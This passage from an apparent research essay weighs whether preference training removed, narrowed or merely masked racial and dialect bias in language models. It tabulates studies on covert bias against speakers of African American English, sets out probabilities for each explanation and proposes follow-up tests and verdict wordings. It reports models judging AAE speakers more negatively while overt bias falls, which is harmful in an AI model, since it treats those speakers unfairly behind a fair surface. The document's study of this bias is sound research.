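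Neither result would be decisive, because the treatment might add a block that responds to both labels and dialect, or it might cut only the link between dialect and a shared mechanism. Researchers would still need to look inside the model to check how the treatment worked. The experiment would also show only whether the biases were connected before training, not whether training then masked one of them.

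### The dialect case

For stereotypes about speakers of AAE, most of the table is empty:

| Observation | Evidence for dialect prejudice |
|---|---|
| Covert bias stays near its old level | Yes, though imprecise: Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, and Barnhart and colleagues compared Llama 3 before and after preference training |
| Overt bias returns in contexts unrelated to race | None known |
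| The returned bias matches the original profile | None known |
| Label and dialect share an internal mechanism | None known |
| Retraining restores overt bias unusually fast | None known |
| Treating covert bias also reduces overt bias | Half of the test: *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* treated covert bias but reports no overt measure afterwards |

Hofmann and colleagues write that mitigating overt stereotypes "does not automatically translate to mitigated covert stereotypes". This result is in the less informative direction of the transfer test. Under the likelihoods from the worked example, the masking and two-dispositions explanations each have a probability of 0.47. If narrowing is included at equal odds, all three have a probability of 0.32, and removal has 0.04. Even if persisting covert bias is strong evidence against removal, as these likelihoods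 assume, the dialect results give no reason to prefer masking to the other two explanations.

It is somewhat unclear how widely covert bias persists in newer models. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, all ten models associated AAE speakers more with negative adjectives when considering them as roommates. By contrast, *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) found almost no bias in three closed models, including GPT-5-mini, when associated characteristics implied a person's group and the passage made the right answer clear. That test is easier than judging a stranger from one sentence, and it did not use dialect as a cue.

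*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) reports that implicit bias rose between GPT-3 and GPT-4o while explicit bias fell. None of the four hypotheses predicts a rise. But these models differ in far more than one stage of training, so the comparison can't show what caused the rise.

The missing half of the transfer test looks feasible. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* includes a model fine-tuned on dialect pairs and a set of prompts that name the dialect. A follow-up could run those prompts before and after fine-tuning, along with prompts that name a race and prompts for a control bias.

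Refusals also complicate the comparison. When asked to rate single tweets, LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 42 per cent of the time for AAE and 39 per cent for SAE before fine-tuning, and about 5 and 3 per cent afterwards. Since the analysis excludes refusals, the scores from before and after fine-tuning come from different sets of tweets. Comparing only the tweets that the model rated both times would remove this problem.

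### Wording a verdict

A conclusion about whether training removed or masked a disposition should state what has the disposition (for example, the weights without a system prompt), which prompts were tried, what the test was, and how large the effect was. A rise from 5 to 8 per cent supports a very different conclusion from a rise from 5 to 38 per cent. "Training hides the bias" does not specify the model, the bias or the contexts, and it is a stronger claim than most tests can support.

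For the invented model, the sentence could become one of these, depending on the results:

| Outcome | Replacement for "training hides the bias" |
|---|---|
| Masked | "Without a system prompt, the trained weights give hostile answers to 5 per cent of prose questions that name Black people. Disabling one mechanism raises this to 38 per cent, with the original adjectives, but barely affects the model from before training. Training masked most of this response." |
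| Weakened or removed | "Training reduced hostile answers to questions that name Black people in all twelve formats we tried, and also reduced bias against texts in AAE. Retraining restored the hostile answers no faster than it created them in a comparison model." |
| Two dispositions | "Training removed the hostile response to racial labels in the formats we tried, but not the bias against texts in AAE. In the model from before training, the two responses depended on different mechanisms, and treating one did not change the other." |
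| Narrowed | "The trained weights answer prose questions about Black people fairly but often give hostile answers in tables. In prose, the word 'Black' no longer activates the old mechanism, and we found nothing that blocks it." |
| Undecided | "Training reduced hostile answers to prose questions that name Black people, but the bias against texts in AAE remained. We do not know whether training masked, narrowed or removed the response to racial labels." |

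Someone who agrees with Choi that a model can't contain a mask for its own disposition can drop the last sentence of the verdict for masking.

A verdict on a product should name the system prompt and any filter as well as the model. A screening tool may rank both dialects equally only because of an instruction in its system prompt, which the next version could leave out.

The dialect study supports an undecided verdict. In nine sentence frames, GPT-3.5 gave more favourable adjectives than GPT-3 for Black people, but showed no clear improvement for speakers of African American English. The models differ in more than human feedback, and the study did not test whether GPT-3's overt prejudice survives in GPT-3.5.
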